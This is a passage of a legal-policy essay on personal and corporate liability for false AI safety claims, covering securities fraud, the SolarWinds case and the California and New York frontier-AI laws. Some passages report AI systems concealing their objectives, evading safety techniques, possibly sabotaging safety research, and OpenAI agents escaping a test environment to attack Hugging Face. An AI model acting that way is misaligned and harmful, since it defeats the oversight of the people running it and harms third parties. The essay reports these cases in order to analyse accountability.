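Or suppose Larkfield had warned investors that "thieves could steal our model weights". This warning would probably be adequate even if it left out the audit's findings, since Engelmayer did not require SolarWinds to list its weaknesses. But it would be misleading if Larkfield knew a theft had already happened. In 2024 the SEC made a similar allegation against Unisys, that the company had called cyber risks hypothetical while knowing of two intrusions linked to Sunburst. Even an adequate warning would not cure the false sentence on the website, just as SolarWinds's warnings did not cure its Security Statement.

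### Who could sue?

The SEC has more ways to reach an individual than investors do:

| Who can sue | Claim | What the individual must have done |
|---|---|---|
| SEC or investors | Fraud under Rule 10b-5 | Made the false statement or joined a scheme, with scienter |
| SEC | Fraud under section 17(a) | Obtained money or deceived buyers, in some cases through negligence alone |
| SEC | Aiding and abetting | Knowingly or recklessly given substantial help to a violation |
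| SEC or investors | Control-person liability | Controlled the person or company that broke the law |
| Investors | False registration statement (section 11) | Signed it or served as a director, without taking reasonable care |

Control-person liability partly makes up for investors' inability to sue for aiding and abetting. Investors must first prove that the company or an employee broke the law, then that the defendant had power over the violator. The defendant can avoid liability by proving that they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Federal courts in New York, but not those in California, also require investors to show that the defendant took some culpable part in the fraud.

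This claim works better against chief executives and major shareholders than against safety chiefs, who rarely control a company. It can also be hard to tell who does. According to Anthropic, its co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company they own, but an independent trust can elect most of the board.

The investors who sued over Sunburst brought both fraud and control-person claims. The judge let the investors proceed against Brown and the private equity firms that controlled SolarWinds. One security researcher told Security Magazine that the biggest point was that the claim against Brown personally survived. Crowell & Moring's *SolarWinds Cyber-Attack Litigation Proceeds Against Company, Investors, and Individual* concluded that public statements by executives, including CISOs, are "fair game" for class actions.

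Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a major risk, but this is harder. SolarWinds's shareholders tried in Delaware and lost in 2022. According to Frantz Ward, the two board committees responsible for cybersecurity had never reported to the full board before Sunburst, but the court found that this fell short of bad faith.

For now, investors seem more likely than the SEC to bring such a case against a lab. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of 7 securities class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. But investors would have to prove a loss, so they would usually sue only after bad news had pushed down the share price.

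### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Fraud law also applies to private labs. Strauss and colleagues point out that private companies escape the regular reporting duties but not the SEC's anti-fraud rules. Frantz Ward's statement that securities exposure "does not apply directly" to privately held organizations is therefore misleading for a company that sells shares to investors. The anti-fraud rules cover funding rounds and sales of shares by employees, and the SEC used them in 2018 against Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos was private. Anthropic (2026) reports raising $65 billion privately in May 2026, so a false safety claim could have cost its investors a great deal while the company was still private.

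Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

A stock market listing makes lawsuits much easier to bring. Buyers in a private round generally have to show that they relied on the false statement. When shares trade in an efficient public market, courts presume that the price reflects public information, so thousands of buyers can sue together even if most never read the lab's website.

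Going public also creates new duties. A listed lab must publish annual and quarterly reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify. It must also follow the four-day rule for reporting material cyber incidents, which could cover a theft of model weights. Under section 11, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false statement in the registration statement without proving scienter. The people mainly at risk are directors and the executives who signed the registration statement. A safety chief who is not a director and did not sign it would usually not be liable under section 11.

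The risk section of Anthropic's registration statement is unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. The company also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

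Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". That may be a fair criticism of the filing's emphasis, but it would make a weak fraud claim, because Engelmayer found SolarWinds's far less dramatic warnings stark enough. Investors would have a stronger claim if they found a specific statement, in the filing or elsewhere, that Anthropic's internal records contradict.

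### Where the comparison is weak

A lab's lawyers would point out that the SolarWinds ruling is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and a judge in California could disagree with it.

There is no settled way to measure whether an AI model is safe, as there is to check whether a company enforces complex passwords. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline, according to Nolan. When a lab says it believes a model poses little risk, it is giving an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. A lab might mislead investors this way if it called a model low-risk and omitted that its own testers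 thought the key test was broken. Honest disagreement among researchers would not be fraud. The SolarWinds reasoning therefore works better for claims about access, testing and other procedures than for the most important claim, that a model won't cause a catastrophe.

The ruling may also give labs a reason to disclose less. SolarWinds faced trial over its specific claims and escaped liability for its vague ones, so a cautious lawyer might tell a lab to cut the details from its safety framework. Labs also face pressure to disclose more. Morningstar advises investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, testing and monitoring. Business customers ask detailed security questions, and some states require large labs to publish safety frameworks. But a lab can answer a big customer's questions in a confidential document, which would leave the public knowing less.

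## Which other laws cover false AI safety claims, and should individuals answer for them?

California and New York both prohibit AI labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines apply to the company. When the US government has charged individuals over claims about AI, it has accused them of lying about what a product could do, not about how safe it was. Personal liability is easiest to defend when an executive knows a safety claim is false and has the power to correct it but fails to do so.

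### What the two state laws prohibit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The rules on false statements are nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in a database of AI policy, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

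| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models and how it manages that risk; for large developers, also whether they follow their safety framework | Same |
| Exception | Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances | Same |
| Who can seek the fine | State attorney general only | State attorney general only |
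| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pays | The large developer | The large developer |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

These laws are easier to break than the main securities fraud rule. To use the exception, a developer must show that it acted reasonably and in good faith, so an honest but careless claim can be a violation. The state doesn't have to prove scienter, and it doesn't matter whether anyone bought shares. This makes the laws useful against false claims about harm to the public, which investors may not care about.

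But "catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with certain weapons, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on elections would not count. Every frontier developer must avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined.

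Neither law makes executives pay penalties. Both define a developer as a "person", which in New York can include an individual, but the developer is whoever trains the model, not an employee who approves a web page.

The fines are also small. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would barely affect a lab that can raise $65 billion in one funding round, although fines for several violations could add up.

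The laws do more about broken promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a commitment is a violation even if the lab meant to keep it. The lab can change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The laws also limit how far a lab can protect itself by saying less, because they list topics the framework must cover. California requires the lab to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for vagueness.

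On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) unit. The unit, headed by Cristy Phillips, will lead enforcement of the state's law, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). A separate state office will receive the incident reports. Congress could still override both laws, and a draft federal bill would restrict state regulation of AI.

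### One statement, two kinds of liability

A false safety claim can break a state AI law and securities law at the same time. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, add in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that investors and regulators can check a company's other statements against the reports the state laws require. In their example, a lab's transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models. If the chief executive tells investors that the incident reporting covers every system customers build on those models, the transparency report is evidence that the claim is false.

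Their main precedent is an investor lawsuit against General Motors, its self-driving car company Cruise and several executives. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to tell regulators what had really happened. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ruled that this mismatch was enough for the investors to allege falsity and scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. The judge also let them challenge the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition, but not the claim that the cars were "fully driverless".

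Investors may find it harder to use the AI reports. Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. In a federal securities suit, investors usually can't demand a company's documents until the suit survives a motion to dismiss, so they would first need a leak, a whistleblower or a published report. The SEC could subpoena the documents.

The laws may also produce evidence about individuals. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. An executive who received a report that a safeguard had failed would struggle to claim ignorance. (The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.)

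### The claims against OpenAI

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have applied them.

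OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were required only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or fine appears to be public.

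If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed that its framework didn't require the safeguards, the good-faith exception would protect its statements about compliance. That exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a court that agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the wording could still find a violation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.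 OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The difference between "ignored" and "missed" would matter in a fraud case against an executive, because ignoring a known escape could show scienter, while missing one might show only carelessness. California's complaint names no executive, but it lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common way to leave room to add people or companies later. Its first page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another law.

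### Cases against individuals

Prosecutors and the SEC have gone after individuals for AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's AI. The most important case is against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate. According to *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed purchases "without human intervention". Its automation rate was allegedly "effectively zero", because contractors in the Philippines, and later Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app seemed to work smoothly.

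In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil suit seeking fines, repayment and a ban on his serving as an officer or director. He pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026 both cases were at an early stage, and a status conference in the criminal case was scheduled for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial rather than a settlement.

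The SEC treated two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, far more lightly in March 2024. It found that both had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have. It settled with the firms alone, and they paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Saniger's alleged conduct was more serious, since he is accused of personally deceiving investors and hiding the evidence.

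Another chief executive, Paul Roberts of the advertising company Kubient, went to prison for a year and a day. The SEC accused him of inventing results for an AI product, but prosecutors described his crime as an accounting fraud scheme, so his sentence is little evidence of how courts would punish someone only for exaggerating claims about AI.

These cases are simpler than a case about AI safety would be, because whether a person or a computer placed an order is a matter of fact, while researchers can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough.

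Security executives often mention Brown alongside Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, but Sullivan's case was about concealment. In November 2016 he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath days earlier. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

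The SEC accused Brown of misleading investors, but it brought only civil claims and dropped them before trial. Sullivan's conviction therefore doesn't show that a security chief is liable for an inaccurate web page. An AI safety chief who hid an incident from a regulator would be much closer to Sullivan's position.

### The case for and against personal liability

The main argument for personal liability is deterrence. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who approved the false claim may lose nothing. An executive who is banned from running public companies can't pass that penalty on to an insurer or employer. When the SEC announced the charges against Brown in 2023, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said SolarWinds and Brown had ignored repeated red flags. He also urged companies to "level with investors about known concerns", but didn't explain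 why suing the company alone wouldn't have been enough.

CISOs and security groups opposed the SEC's approach in a brief to the court, warning that it would discourage candid internal discussion of weaknesses and deter people from taking security jobs. The first concern is especially serious for AI labs, which rely on their own staff to find dangerous behavior before release. If a memo saying "this safeguard doesn't work" could later be evidence against its author, some people will soften the warning or give it only in a meeting.

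A safety chief can reduce this risk by writing the memo and then correcting the website. Deliberately staying ignorant is not a reliable defense, because recklessness can be enough for fraud.

But correcting the website requires authority. An AI safety chief may know more than anyone about a failed safeguard but be unable to delay a release or overrule the chief executive. Making the safety chief the main defendant would punish the executive most likely to have raised the problem. It would be fairer to start with whoever had the final say, and to treat a documented attempt to correct the claim as strong evidence of good faith.

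A lawsuit also punishes people before anything is proved. Brown was a defendant for just over two years in a case that ended without a finding. That is a reason to sue individuals only when there is strong evidence that they knew a claim was false, and to fine the company for careless mistakes.

### Certification, audits and safe harbors

Requiring signed certification would settle in advance who is responsible. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the executives who certify a public company's financial reports can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. California considered a similar requirement for AI in SB 1047. A draft in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Legislators later removed the perjury penalty,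 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Certification would put responsibility on someone with authority, but senior executives might protect themselves by asking subordinates to certify each part. SolarWinds did something similar, and the SEC used Brown's sub-certifications against him. The certificate should cover only facts, such as whether the lab ran the tests it described, because few honest executives could swear that a model is safe.

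Outside audits would check the claim itself, ideally before anyone relied on it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independently auditing AI models, according to StateScoop. Audits would complement personal liability, because a clean audit would help an executive show good faith and a bad one would make it hard to claim ignorance. Audits work less well where nobody agrees on how to measure safety, and an auditor who depends on the lab for business may go easy on it.

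A safe harbor would protect people who correct mistakes quickly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act of 2025 would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they publish technical documentation and update it within 30 days of discovering a serious failure. The bill covers harm from the products, not false statements to investors, and would protect developers rather than individual executives.

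Neither state law has a specific safe harbor for prompt correction, though New York offers a small incentive for it by allowing a fine of $1,000 for each day a large developer fails to correct false information it gave when registering with the state. A similar rule for safety claims could give an executive a short period to fix or withdraw a statement after learning that it was false. The rule should exclude statements the executive knew were false from the start, because otherwise a lab could lie until someone noticed. In the invented Larkfield example, it would protect the safety chief for correcting the page soon after the March audit, but not for leaving it up until the June share sale.
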